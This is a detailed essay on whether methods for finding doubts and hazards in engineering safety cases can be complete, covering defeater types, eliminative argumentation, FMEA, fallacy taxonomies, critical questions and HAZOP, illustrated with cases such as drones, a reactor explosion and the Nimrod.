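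In their 2012 report, Goodenough and colleagues state that every defeater belongs to exactly one type, which seems too strong. They later gave the example "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird" and classed the discovery that Tweety is a penguin as a rebutting defeater. Prakken and Horty build two attacks from the same discovery. One concludes that Tweety cannot fly, and the other only that what most birds do is a poor guide to what penguins do. Overlaps like this matter little for completeness, since a reviewer who can't decide between two types has already thought of the doubt.

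Defeaters can have defeaters of their own. Suppose someone doubts the monitor because the date on its calibration sticker has expired, and a technician then produces a log showing that she recalibrated it yesterday but forgot to change the sticker. The log, which could itself be questioned, defeats the doubt and restores the original argument to the strength it had before anyone noticed the sticker. It doesn't make the argument any stronger than that, because it provides no evidence about the wind.

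A doubt can remove the support for a conclusion without proving the conclusion false. Pollock imagines people in a windowless room who hear from Jones that it is raining and from Smith, who is just as reliable, that it is not. They should believe neither. Similarly, if a second monitor as good as the first shows a charge of 40%, that doesn't prove the battery is low, but the argument for flying has lost its support.

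### Why three types might be enough

The case for exhaustiveness takes only a few lines. Let P stand for all the premises together and C for the claim.

- If P is true, and "if P, then C" holds in this case, then C is true.
- So if C is false, either P is false or "if P, then C" does not hold in this case.

If a safety argument reaches a false claim, at least one premise is false or the inference has failed. Undermining defeaters are doubts about the premises and undercutting defeaters are doubts about the inference, so every such fault falls under one of these two types.

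Rebutting defeaters are not needed for this proof. They indicate that something is wrong, but not where. After the identical drone runs out of power, the engineers still have to find out whether its battery held less than they thought or the flight used more. Rebutting defeaters are worth looking for anyway, because evidence of failure often turns up before anyone can explain it.

The proof covers only false claims, but reviewers of safety cases should also worry about claims that are true by luck. Goodenough and his co-authors borrow an example from Toulmin: Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen. If both his parents were foreigners who had not settled there, his birthplace did not make him British. But he may have become British later by living in the United Kingdom. The premise and the claim would then both be true, but the argument would still be worthless.

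To catch this, "the inference holds" has to mean that the premises are a good reason to believe the claim in these circumstances, not just that the premises and the claim are both true. The two headings are still exhaustive, because an argument can fail to support its claim only if something is wrong with its premises or they are not a good enough reason to believe the claim.

This argument is sound, but "the inference fails" is a very broad heading. It covers strong wind, cold weather, a lost pilot and anything else that could go wrong while the premises are true. The guideword OTHER THAN is similarly broad.

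The number of headings also depends on how the author writes the argument. Suppose the author adds a premise that nothing will make this flight use more energy than a 90% charge provides. The claim then follows deductively, and the possibility of wind becomes a doubt about that premise. In Prakken's framework, a critic can attack only the premises of a deductive argument, so one heading would be enough. Prakken and Horty think it is unnatural to treat all reasoning as deductive, because people can often accept every premise and reject the conclusion without contradicting themselves. Rewriting the argument changes where a reviewer records the doubt about wind, but it doesn't help anyone notice it.

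An argument can have a gap even when one of its inferences is certain. In an example from the 2012 report, a small program is listed as having four blocks of code, and the question is whether any of them contains an "egregious" error, one that makes every run of the faulty block fail. If every block has run successfully at least once, then by definition no block contains such an error, so nobody can undercut this inference. The next inference, from "no block contains an egregious error" to "the program contains no egregious error", fails if the program has a fifth block that nobody listed.

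### Eliminative argumentation

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein made the three types into a working method, which they set out at length in 2015 under the name eliminative argumentation. The method draws on an idea that goes back to Francis Bacon and was developed in the twentieth century by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. On this view, a successful test adds to confidence in a claim only if it removes some reason to doubt the claim.

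Whoever writes the case starts at the main claim and works down. They look for counterexamples to each claim, reasons why each piece of evidence might not be valid, and conditions under which each inference rule would not hold. They then need evidence or argument to eliminate each of these defeaters, and that evidence or argument is open to doubt in turn. They draw the result as a diagram called a confidence map.

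The 2013 paper applies this to a keypad on a medical device. The claim is that the designers have dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad's design. The paper suggests three rebutting defeaters: users may press two keys at once, they may interpret the markings differently, or one press may register twice. The rule connecting these to the claim is roughly "if the designers have dealt with every design error identified, they have dealt with entry errors caused by the design". An obvious undercutting defeater for this rule is that the designers may not have identified every design error, so the confidence map includes the doubt that the list may be incomplete.

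One branch of the map concerns the claim that the keypad's markings are unambiguous. There are two pieces of evidence, a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors. Goodenough and colleagues list six defeaters:

- The reviewers may have looked at an old design.
- The review process may have been deficient.
- The logs may be inaccurate.
- There may have been too few trials to expose an ambiguity.
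- The users in the trials may have been atypical.
- The conditions of use may have been atypical.

In the example, the first four doubts have been eliminated and the last two remain. The notation for this is 4|6, read "four out of six". It is not a fraction and does not mean the claim has a two-thirds chance of being true. Goodenough and his co-authors care mainly about the two remaining doubts, because someone could still investigate them.

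They have good reason to play down the total, because it depends on how the author lists the doubts, even when the program and the test stay the same. In the program with four blocks, one successful test runs three of them and leaves one untested. If the author lists a possible error in each block, the score for these doubts is three out of four. The program also has just two paths from start to finish, so if the author lists a possible error in each path instead, the score is one out of two.

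A weakness that matters more for completeness is that the score measures progress through a list of doubts, and a short list is easier to finish. A team that thinks of three doubts and eliminates them all has what the method calls total confidence, while a team that thinks of ten and eliminates nine does not, though it has probably done the better job. The score also does not account for how likely each doubt is to be right, a problem that the 2012 report left for later work.

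The 2012 report allows two responses to a defeater that turns out to be true. If engineers find that a system sometimes fails in the cold, they can fix the system or change the claim to "the system works reliably as long as nobody uses it below freezing". Later users of the method also accept some doubts. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) mark a doubt "residual" when they judge it acceptable without further argument, so that readers of the case can see which doubts remain.

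The software company BlackBerry QNX had prepared six assurance cases for its operating system by other methods, and all of them had satisfied its auditors. It built the case for the 2018 certification by eliminating doubts. The company says that doubting the structure of the argument as well as the evidence appears to make the case "more honest". That is a user's impression, and a count of the faults that the earlier cases had missed would make it more persuasive.

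### Have all the doubts been found?

In a footnote to the 2012 report, the inventors of eliminative argumentation say that "we will never be able to identify all potential defeaters", just as a hazard analysis is unlikely to identify every hazard. A system's surroundings may change, or people may use it in ways nobody imagined. The aim is to find as many defeaters as is reasonable and practicable.

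The 2013 paper acknowledges that most people find this disturbing at first. A reviewer can in principle go on raising doubts for ever, but in practice the person writing the argument stops when a claim seems so obvious that no further doubt is credible. This is a judgement, and the benefit of the method is that other people can see where it was made and disagree.

Diemert and colleagues, who include two of the three original inventors, write that listing doubts is not enough to deal with confirmation bias. They argue that it replaces the question of whether the evidence fully supports the claim with the question of whether the author has identified every doubt, and answering that takes a separate argument. They compare the list of doubts to the list of failure modes in an FMEA. An author could defend that list by citing experienced staff and a systematic method, but some doubt about its completeness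 would remain.

*Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015), a set of slides by one of the inventors, seems to go further than the 2012 footnote when it says that an eliminative argument "identifies all sources of doubt for an argument". The two are consistent if a "source" means a part of the argument that someone could doubt. An author can examine every claim, piece of evidence and inference, and a reviewer can check the confidence map to see that this has happened. The footnote concerns whether that examination finds every doubt.

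### What Assurance 2.0 does differently

An author using eliminative argumentation builds the case out of doubts, while one using Assurance 2.0 normally builds a positive argument and uses defeaters to challenge it. Bloomfield and colleagues designed their software to handle eliminative arguments too, but they regard defeaters as temporary. Once the author has refuted a defeater, it remains in the file only as commentary for later reviewers who have the same worry.

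The three types matter much less in this method. A reviewer can attach a defeater to any part of the diagram, including another defeater, without saying what type it is. Even "I think there's something missing here" is acceptable. Whoever investigates the defeater gives it a supporting argument, which others can then attack.

One way to refute a defeater is with a second-level defeater, but Bloomfield and his co-authors warn that if the claim is A and the defeater is "not A", replying "not not A" just repeats the claim. The reply should usually attack something specific in the argument for the defeater. In the drone example, answering "the monitor is uncalibrated" with "no, it isn't" would not help, but citing the technician's log attacks the reason for the doubt, which is the date on the sticker.

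The method also makes stricter demands on the positive argument. Each step should come close to a deduction, and when an author splits a claim into parts, a "sideclaim" can state the condition under which the split works. Bloomfield and his co-authors give the example of a defeater that attacks a sideclaim by alleging that the author has overlooked some cases. The author therefore has to defend the claim that the list of cases is complete, whereas in eliminative argumentation the author has to eliminate a doubt about its completeness.

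None of this helps anyone think of a doubt in the first place. Bloomfield and his co-authors say so, and leave the systematic search for defeaters to a separate document. But their standard of "indefeasible" confidence depends on that search, because it includes confidence that no overlooked doubt could change the verdict. Rushby (2017), one of the method's designers, gives a more realistic version, in which we cannot imagine any new evidence that would change our belief. Relying on this test alone is worrying, because a team with little imagination will pass it sooner.

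### Doubts that seem to fit nowhere

Some doubts concern the people who wrote or approved the argument. If a reviewer learns that the engineer who approved the drone's safety case was exhausted, or had been promised a bonus for finishing early, it is reasonable to trust the case less, even though the reviewer has found nothing wrong with the battery reading, the inference or the claim. It isn't obvious which heading this doubt belongs under.

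A defender can reply that the case already relied on the engineer's judgement and that the author should have written this down. "The engineer found no problem, so there is probably no problem" is a defeasible inference, and the engineer's exhaustion undercuts it. The keypad example treats a deficient design review the same way.

The reply works, but it shows how far such a doubt can spread. Prakken and Horty discuss a witness, John, who says that he is not credible. If people believe him, they have a reason not to believe him. They should not discard his statement as a paradox and go on trusting him about everything else, such as whether the suspect hit the victim. Pollock revised his theory in the 1990s largely to deal properly with self-defeating arguments. A doubt about an engineer similarly undercuts every step that rests on that engineer's word, which could be hundreds in a large case.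 Someone who examines the steps one at a time may never raise the doubt, because no single step looks worse than the others. The people it concerns may also be the ones who decide whether to dismiss it.

Doubts about what the claim means, or leaves out, are a bigger problem for this view. "The battery charge is sufficient to complete the flight" might or might not include a reserve in case the drone has to divert. If it does not, the premises can be true, the inference sound and the claim true as written, and the drone can still fall on someone because a closed landing site forced it to fly further. This does not refute the proof of exhaustiveness, because the proof covers only arguments that fail to establish their claims, and this argument established its claim.

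A doubt about what a claim leaves out can be treated as an attack on the step from that claim to the one above it, unless the claim is at the top of the argument. The claim about the battery presumably supports a broader claim that the flight is safe, and the missing reserve undercuts the step between them. But if "the flight is safe" leaves out the privacy of people on the ground, or the author means something weaker by "safe" than the public does, the written case has no higher step for a reviewer to undercut. The only remaining step is from the truth of the top claim to the decision to fly, and somebody outside the case usually takes it.

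Bloomfield and colleagues touch on this problem in a footnote, where they note that a challenge just below the top claim may suggest that the case is establishing the wrong claim, which would call everything beneath it into question. Their software nevertheless passes doubts only upwards, because they see no uncontested rule for how doubt should spread. A reviewer can still attach a doubt to the top claim, but has to think to ask whether it is the right claim.

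Eliminative argumentation can make the problem worse, because it lets engineers narrow a claim to avoid a true defeater. For example, if they exclude use below freezing from the claim, the defeater no longer applies and the case looks stronger, but a customer who lives somewhere cold still faces the same danger.

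## The view that the list should come from past failures

People using guidewords or defeater types still have to think of the specific problems themselves, such as a worn pump or a strong wind. Many engineers would rather start from a record of what has gone wrong before. Pumps break in fairly few ways, and people who write safety arguments often repeat each other's mistakes. A list of these failures and mistakes will never be exhaustive, but it might still help people find more problems than a few broad headings that cover everything.

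### Failure modes of a pump

The main method of this kind for hazards is FMEA, and its origin is disputed. *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) dates it to 1949 but notes that the literature gives various years and inventors. The 1949 source is usually said to be a US military procedure, MIL-P-1629. In *History of FMEA*, on a forum for quality engineers, Jimmy123 asked whether anyone had ever seen it. The Reliability Analysis Center, a data centre sponsored by the US military, credits NASA instead in its guide *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993).

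According to the same guide, the vast majority of analyses in the early 1990s followed the military standard MIL-STD-1629A, the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). A standards retailer's entry for *MIL-STD-1629 Revision A* (1980) lists it as withdrawn, apparently in August 1998. The international standard is now IEC 60812.

An FMEA usually works upwards, from a component to its failure modes and from each mode to its effects. Under the military standard, the analysts first describe what each item is supposed to do and what would count as failing to do it. They draw diagrams of how the items depend on each other. For each item, they list the failure modes and their probable causes, and trace the effects of each mode on the item, its assembly and the whole system. They give each mode one of four severity classes, from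 minor (an unscheduled repair) to catastrophic (a death or the loss of the system). They also note how an operator would detect the failure and what could compensate for it. Finally, they recommend a change or explain why none is needed.

What counts as a failure mode depends on the level of the analysis. In an analysis of a pump's parts, "the seal leaks" is a failure mode of the seal, but in an analysis of the whole cooling system, the same leak is a cause of the failure mode "the pump delivers too little water".

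To help make the analysis complete, the standard requires analysts to check every item against at least seven typical failure conditions. T2 Laboratories took its cooling water straight from the city supply. Suppose it had instead used an electric pump to move water from a tank to the jacket. An analyst applying the seven conditions might then produce this table.

| Condition | How the pump might fail | Effect on the reactor |
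|---|---|---|
| Premature operation | It starts before the reaction is under way | The mixture stays cold and the reaction is slow to start |
| Failure to operate when required | The motor has burnt out and does not start | The reactor overheats |
| Intermittent operation | A loose wire makes it cut in and out | The temperature swings and becomes hard to control |
| Failure to stop when required | A switch sticks and the pump keeps running | The reactor gets too cold and the reaction stalls |
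| Loss of output during operation | The coupling between motor and pump breaks | The reactor overheats once the water in the jacket has boiled away |
| Degraded output | The impeller, which drives the water, wears down | The reactor overheats slowly, perhaps only on hot days |
| Other conditions peculiar to the item | A seal leaks water onto the floor | None, unless the water reaches stored sodium, which reacts violently with it |

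The left-hand column owes little to experience. Its first six entries look like the York group's guidewords for software, and "other" serves the same purpose as OTHER THAN in HAZOP. The middle column draws on experience. The standard tells analysts to identify the possible and probable failure modes from reliability tests on the same equipment, ideally under the same conditions of use. If there are no such tests, they should use records of similar items in similar use. An FMEA therefore combines a short closed list with a long open one, and most of the failure modes come from the open list.

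### What a record of failures adds

A failure mode is more specific than a deviation. A HAZOP team that reaches "less flow" still has to think of a worn impeller as a cause, whereas an engineer with a maintenance record for this type of pump can find it there. The team could overlook a leaking seal even more easily, because it has little to do with the pump's purpose of cooling a reactor, but anyone who has maintained pumps knows that seals leak.

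An auditor can also check more easily that an FMEA has covered everything it was supposed to. The auditor can compare the worksheets with the list of parts from the drawings, and the standard requires the final report to name every item the analysts left out and say why. A HAZOP has no equivalent check on its parameters, because a parameter that nobody thought of leaves no blank entry in the worksheets.

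The standard also requires a separate list of single failure points, which are items with no backup whose failure would make the system fail. T2's cooling system would have belonged on that list. An FMEA would probably have been less useful for judging severity. Analysts have to classify each failure by its worst potential consequence, but someone who expected the rupture disk to relieve the pressure might have classed the broken coupling as marginal. To see the danger, they would have needed to know about the second reaction, just as a HAZOP team would.

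Lists of failure modes can also grow, which may be their greatest advantage. The Reliability Analysis Center continuously collected failure data from test laboratories, manufacturers and users of equipment. It published distributions of failure modes, which give the share of recorded failures that took each form for each type of component. Engineers could use these distributions in their own analyses, so a company could benefit from data on failures that happened elsewhere.

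Engineers use these shares to rank failure modes. Let λ be the rate at which a pump fails per hour of running, t the number of hours it runs, α the share of its failures that take a given mode, and β the chance that this mode leads to the loss in question. The criticality of the mode is then

C = α × β × λ × t

Suppose that a pump fails once in 50,000 hours on average and runs for 1,000 hours, that one failure in five is a broken coupling, and that half of these would destroy the reactor. Then the chance of losing the reactor to a broken coupling is C = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.00002 × 1,000 = 0.002, or about one in 500. (These figures are invented, and a real pump might do much better.) The values of α, each mode's share of the failures, add up to 1 across the listed modes, so the calculation treats the list as complete and gives a mode that nobody has recorded a share of zero.

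*Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) provides a recent example of a shared list. It covers 62 published hazard analyses of X-ray treatment, three-quarters of which used FMEA. In hospitals, the "components" are usually steps in a process, such as planning the dose. The review pooled 579 high-risk failure modes from the course of a patient's treatment, about 317 of them distinct. Mistakes in prescribing the dose appeared 25 times, mistakes in contouring (outlining the tumour and nearby organs) 21 times, and failures to identify the patient correctly before treatment 20 times. A hospital about to install its first machine would do well to start from this list.

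Hindmarsh and colleagues warn against reusing another hospital's risk scores, though, because the chance of an error and the chance of catching it depend on local procedures. The pooled list also has gaps, because some studies published every failure mode they had identified while others published only a selection of the worst. It has no entries under "immobilization and positioning", and a reader can't tell from the list whether that step is safe, analysts filed its failures under treatment, or nobody looked hard enough.

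### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, and its brakes did not work for about nine seconds. It ran off the end of the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire. Yuan and Kelly (2011), in *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, explain that a safety feature kept the brakes from working until both wheels were on the ground, because braking in the air can be dangerous. A crosswind had tilted the aircraft, so it landed on one wheel. They attribute the accident to an undiscovered hazard that led to an error in the specification, rather than to a component failure.

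An FMEA of the parts would probably not have found this. The analysts would have reached "failure to operate when required" and looked for a cause, such as a jammed valve or a dead sensor. The standard also allows them to list functions instead of parts, so they could have asked a better question, how "slow the aircraft after landing" might fail. But answering it would have meant imagining a landing on one wheel, and a record of broken parts would not have helped with that. This is the kind of accident Leveson had in mind when she objected to the older methods. The military standard does not apply to software. Engineers have since adapted FMEA to software, but a program that does what its specification requires still has no failure to list.

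Combinations of failures are another weak point. Under the standard, analysts treat each failure as the only one in the system. If that failure would go unnoticed, they must also consider a second one, and if the failed item is a backup, they must include the failure that made the backup necessary. They are also supposed to consider other dangerous combinations, but a plant with 200 failure modes has 19,900 pairs, too many to fill in a worksheet for each.

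### Mistakes in published safety arguments

People who review safety arguments have drawn up comparable lists of fallacies, or mistakes in reasoning. After studying several accidents, including one in which a system meant to warn of aircraft flying too low had failed, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues suspected that bad reasoning was common in safety arguments. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), two of them read three published safety cases and marked every fallacy they noticed.

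One safety case concerned a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. The reviewers found 29 fallacies in its nine pages of diagrams. For example, the case included the claim that there was enough evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three of the four premises given for it were only that somebody had specified parts of the training. In a second case, about managing all of Europe's airspace as a single system, the reviewers found 14 fallacies. Part of the argument was that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe, which left out what happens when aircraft are handed over between controllers in neighbouring regions.

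The third case, which argued that a clay formation in Switzerland could hold radioactive waste safely for ten million years, did much better. The reviewers agreed on only two fallacies in it, both omissions of evidence.

By their published tallies, the two reviewers found 45 fallacies in total, of which only eight were on both lists. This count exaggerates their disagreement, because one reviewer stopped marking a bad inference that kept recurring in the first case, while the other marked it every time. But they also disagreed about which wording was ambiguous. In the first case, each found two ambiguous passages, with none in common.

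To make their own list, Greenwell and colleagues took five general catalogues of fallacies, the longest of which had 107 entries, and cut them down to 33 that seemed likely to turn up in safety arguments. They sorted these into eight groups:

- circular reasoning, where the argument assumes what it is meant to prove
- diversionary arguments, which bury a weak claim in irrelevant material
- fallacious appeals, for example to an authority in the wrong field
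- mathematical fallacies, such as relying on too small a sample
- unsupported assertions
- anecdotal arguments, which show that a claim holds in some cases and go no further
- omission of key evidence
- linguistic fallacies, such as vagueness

They first grouped the fallacies by a philosopher's division into irrelevant premises, unacceptable premises or inferences, and insufficient evidence. They gave it up partly because people could use it only if they already knew what was wrong with an argument. The new groups mostly follow the kind of argument being made, so a reviewer who sees statistics can turn to the mathematical fallacies before suspecting anything. I think a good test for any list of doubts is whether a reviewer can use it before knowing what is wrong, and that the three types of defeater do rather badly on it, because a reviewer can classify a doubt as undercutting only after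 thinking of it.

One of the 33 entries, "arguing from ignorance", concerns completeness. Its example is a claim that the engineers have identified all the credible hazards because there is no evidence of any others. This reasoning is fallacious if nobody looked for others but acceptable if a thorough enough search found none, so the question of how thorough a search has to be remains. The airspace example falls under another entry, "fallacious composition", which means inferring that a system is safe because its parts are. That entry might prompt a reviewer to ask about the interactions that an FMEA tends to miss.

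The list's compilers dropped "hasty generalisation", although one reviewer had found four examples, because the term was broad enough to cover most of the other fallacies. They kept the more specific entries instead. They also assumed that nobody would try to deceive on purpose, and they dropped wishful thinking because it was unlikely to appear explicitly in a safety argument. That is probably true, but an assumption can do harm without being written down as a premise, as the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" did.

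Greenwell and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive. They were somewhat reassured by how much the five catalogues overlapped, which suggests that philosophers agree about the common fallacies, though the overlap may partly reflect philosophers reading one another's work. Greenwell and colleagues expected the list to grow as investigators traced accidents to faulty arguments, and they planned trials in which some reviewers would use the list and others would not.

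### Seven categories of defeater

Fallacies are only part of what can be wrong with a safety argument, since a logical argument can still rest on a faulty test. Gohar and colleagues therefore tried to classify defeaters of every kind. They searched for papers published between 2004 and 2024 that contained safety arguments, but many included part of a safety case and didn't mention defeaters. After dropping these and adding their own work on drones, they had six safety arguments from ten papers.

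They then used open coding, a social science method in which researchers start without fixed categories and label each item as they read. Two of them worked independently, creating a new label whenever a defeater did not fit an existing one. They compared their labels, merged those that overlapped, and were left with seven categories.

| Category | What is wrong | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The reasoning | The drone receives a signal on the ground, so it will receive one in the air |
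| Contextual | Conditions in use differ from those the argument assumes | The battery comes loose during the flight |
| Evidence validity | The data or tests | The tests that set the maximum wind speed left out turbulent wind |
| Requirements | What the engineers asked for | Nobody required the diagnostics to check the communications system |
| Structural | The design | An electrical short damages the transmitter and there is no backup |
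| Adversarial | Somebody is trying to cause harm | An attacker jams the radio link |
| Uncertainty | What people know or can predict | Random turbulence makes the drone fail to avoid an obstacle |

These categories are easier to use than Pollock's. A reviewer can ask "Could somebody do this on purpose?" about any part of an argument, and safety engineers may forget to ask it because they are used to accidents. The logical fallacies have about eighteen subtypes, which come mostly from Greenwell's project but are sorted into the three groups that Greenwell and colleagues had abandoned.

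Gohar and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. Wind, for example, appears in four of the seven. It can be stronger than the pilot expected (contextual), more turbulent than in the tests (evidence validity) or simply random (uncertainty), and an argument based only on the current wind speed may leave out gusts (a logical fallacy). These overlaps do little harm to a search and may even help, since they give a reviewer several chances to think of wind. But they make it unwise to judge whether a safety case is weak on evidence or strong on design by counting the defeaters in each category.

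The sample is also very small, because companies rarely publish their safety cases, and six arguments can hardly represent aircraft, medical devices and railways. The categories depend heavily on who does the sorting. In another thesis, *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters*, Khakzad Shahandashti (2024) divides the weaknesses of assurance cases into four kinds of uncertainty, three of which Gohar and colleagues treat as subtypes of a single category.

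The warning that the literature may reinforce known patterns seems to me the most serious, because doubts are recorded differently from hazards. A pump that breaks in an unexpected way still has to be repaired, so the failure can enter the record even though nobody predicted it. A doubt enters a published safety argument only if somebody thought of it, and one that everyone overlooked goes unrecorded unless there is an accident and an investigator works out what the argument missed. The list is therefore closer to a record of the doubts people have thought of than to a record of past failures.

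The "ontological" subtype of defeater is meant to cover unknown unknowns, such as an unforeseen phenomenon that makes a drone misidentify obstacles. It gives any surprise a place on the list, but a reviewer who reads it will not know where to look. Gohar and colleagues also note that fixed categories might limit people's creativity, and they leave tests with real users to later work.

### Questions that go with a pattern of argument

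A reviewer could also start from the kind of argument and ask what usually goes wrong with it, using critical questions like those Prakken sorted. Logicians call a common pattern of argument a scheme. Gordon and Walton, in *The Carneades Argumentation Framework*, credit Arthur Hastings with the idea of attaching critical questions to each scheme. The philosopher Douglas Walton developed many of these schemes.

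In an argument from expert opinion, someone is an expert in a subject and says that something in that subject is true, so it is plausibly true. Suppose that T2 had written a safety case with the argument "our chemist says that this recipe cannot run out of control". Walton's six questions, which Yuan and Kelly recommend to safety engineers, would then apply as follows:

- How credible is the chemist as an expert?
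- Is the chemist an expert in the right field? Someone can be good at making a compound and know little about runaway reactions.
- What exactly did the chemist say? Perhaps it was only that about 110 test batches had shown no extreme behaviour.
- Is the chemist personally reliable? A bonus for starting production on time would be a reason to worry.
- Do other experts agree?
- What evidence is there? The tests used a one-litre reactor and never went above 380°F.

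The question about evidence leads almost directly to the temperature that mattered. The right question is easy to pick out after the explosion, but a reviewer has only six questions to consider, and each is concrete enough to answer.

Logicians disagree about whether an unanswered critical question defeats an argument. On one theory, asking the question is enough until the argument's author replies. On another, the challenger needs some evidence that there is a problem. Gordon and Walton think that different questions call for different rules. It seems reasonable, for instance, that T2 should have to show what its chemist tested, and that anyone who accuses the chemist of dishonesty should have to give a reason. If asking were always enough, a reviewer could hold up any safety case by reading out the checklist. But a reviewer who suspects a gap and lacks access to the laboratory would get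 nowhere if every question needed evidence.

Yuan and Kelly wrote ten schemes for safety engineering, each with one to five questions. The most general is the argument from hazard avoidance, which concludes that the system is acceptably safe because the engineers have dealt with all identified hazards. Its first question is "How complete is the list of identified hazards?" That is the right question. The suggested answer appeals to the engineers' experience and to standard techniques such as HAZOP, but this leaves the same doubt about whether the HAZOP was complete.

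The worked example, taken from a textbook, is an insulin pump with eight hazards. One of them, an allergic reaction, was missing from the three-item hazard log that Hawkins used as an example. Anyone who compared the two lists would have quickly noticed the gap. Some of the other extra items, such as a flat battery, are arguably causes of too little insulin rather than separate hazards, so the longer list's advantage is slightly smaller than it looks.

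The Nimrod shows how an accident can produce new questions. Its safety case had identified fuel leaks as a hazard but rated them "improbable" on the basis of past service data. Yuan and Kelly turned this reasoning into a scheme, the argument from historical data, with five questions:

- How good is the source? The incident database might have left out minor leaks.
- Do other sources agree? Maintenance staff thought that leaks were far more frequent than the generic data suggested.
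- Does the number justify the label "improbable"?
- Will the future resemble the past?
- Has anything changed? Engineers had modified the Nimrod for refuelling in the air.

They suggest that asking these questions might have prevented the accident. That may be so, but the questions fit the accident so well partly because they match criticisms that Haddon-Cave's review had already made. The questions will be more useful when asked about the next old aircraft. They are also good questions to ask about FMEA, since a list of recorded failure modes is an argument from historical data. If the designers have changed the pump's motor or its working temperature, the old list may no longer describe how the pump fails.

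Even people who know a doubt well can leave it off their own list. Yuan and Kelly's scheme for the argument from formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that software meets its specification, has only one critical question, which is whether the engineers carried out the proof properly. But when Yuan and Kelly introduce the scheme, they also question whether the mathematical model accurately represents the real system. A reviewer who worked only from the critical question would miss that doubt. Yuan and Kelly present their schemes as a start and planned to add more, such as one for reusing old components.

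### Recording how someone found a doubt

In *Defeater Cards* (June 2026), the drone researchers Gohar, Hunter and colleagues derived sixteen criteria for documenting a defeater well after someone has raised it, drawing on 46 papers on safety cases and related fields. Their template, the Defeater Card, arranges the criteria under the questions what, why, who, when, where and how. A completed card states which part of the argument the doubt affects, why it matters, what expertise the people who examined it had, when and where the problem arises, and how the engineers have responded.

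The most important field on a card for judging completeness is the source of the doubt, such as an expert review, an incident report or a software tool. The criteria distinguish a systematic search from a lucky find. If all thirty cards in a safety case came from a single meeting of three engineers, a reader has reason to think that other people would find more doubts, but the reader could be more confident if several independent searches kept finding the same thirty. Readers need the source to tell these cases apart, because the list of doubts would be the same in both.

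One example card concerns a drone that flies out of its pilot's sight and has to avoid other aircraft. It combines information from radar, a camera and the position signals that other aircraft broadcast. The safety argument assumed that several sensors would be more reliable than one. The card describes how the drone can switch back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore" when the sensors disagree. The researchers noticed this in simulated trials and then confirmed it in flight tests in the Arizona desert. The switching delayed evasive manoeuvres in two of the eight flights.

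Having all this on one page helps a reader spot problems. The card lists partly hidden objects and radar clutter among the causes of the disagreement, but the remedy is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun. That may help with glare, but it would do nothing about radar clutter. The card does state that some risk remains, including from several sensors degrading at once.

Somebody needs a doubt before they can fill in a card, so a card cannot prompt the first thought that something is wrong. It may help them develop the doubt, and Gohar and colleagues describe the card as a tool for drawing out ideas as well as recording them. They complain that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work", and a person who has to say when, where and why it doesn't work will have to think harder. In their other main example, a device made of DNA, filling in the card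 brought out assumptions about reaction speeds that were unstated in the original argument. So far the evidence comes from the researchers' own examples, and they leave studies of other users to future work.

Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors choose which doubts to record so that a safety case looks well tested. Someone could carefully record twenty minor doubts and leave out a serious one. Gohar and colleagues suggest formal criteria for completeness, outside assessors, and software that draws doubts from logs and past failures, but they have not yet worked out the criteria.

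## What the categories cover and what they leave out

Engineers who compile lists of past failures admit that their lists have gaps. Supporters of guidewords and defeater types claim that their categories are complete, citing short proofs that every deviation falls under some guideword and every fault in an argument under some type of defeater. The proofs are correct, but they apply only to the plant as drawn and the argument as written. The real plant may differ from its drawing, and the argument may depend on things its author never wrote down.

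### Guidewords and defeater types side by side

| | HAZOP guidewords | Defeater types |
|---|---|---|
| What people divide into parts | A drawing of the plant, which they divide into nodes, each with a design intent and several parameters | A written argument, which they divide into claims, evidence and inference steps |
| What prompts they apply | Seven guidewords (eleven with the time words), each combined with every parameter | One prompt for each part: rebut the claim, undermine the evidence or undercut the inference |
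| What a cell yields | A deviation such as "more flow", which still needs causes and consequences | A place to look for a doubt |
| Residual category | OTHER THAN | Undercutting, which covers anything that could go wrong while the premises are true |
| What the scheme presupposes | The drawing is accurate and the team has chosen the right parameters | The author has written down every premise and chosen the right top claim |

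### Missing pipes and missing premises

A HAZOP team works from a drawing of the plant's vessels, pipes, valves and instruments. If the drawing leaves out a pipe, that pipe belongs to no node, and nothing prompts the team to ask what happens if it leaks. Arguments can leave things out too. Suppose the author of the drone's safety case relies on a battery reading from 9 a.m. and assumes that nobody has swapped the battery since. The argument has no premise about swapping, so nothing prompts a reviewer to undermine that assumption.

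Both omissions technically fit the categories. If acid from the missing pipe ran into a vessel that is on the drawing, the team could record it under AS WELL AS, and a swapped battery would undercut the step from the reading to the claim. But somebody would have to think of the pipe or the swap without help from the categories.

*Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP* (Wu and Lind, 2017) reproduces an analysis of how hazard studies go wrong, which lists 17 causes and gives real examples for 12, mostly from investigations by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. At a plant that released oleum, a fuming form of sulphuric acid, the drawing did not show an emergency power supply, and the study team lacked information about the dangers of using it to transfer the acid. The study at BP's Texas City refinery did not consider start-up or shutdown.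 A study for the company Sterigenics did not evaluate any explosion scenarios for explosive concentrations.

The listed causes and examples suggest that the guidewords themselves are rarely the problem. Only one of the 17 causes is a failure to consider a valid guideword. Its example is Formosa Plastics, which the US workplace safety regulator cited for leaving out key guidewords for batch processes. Another entry, for limitations inherent in the method, would presumably cover deviations that no guideword could express, but it has no example. About half of the examples involve gaps in the drawing, in the variables and operating modes considered, or in what the team knew about the process.

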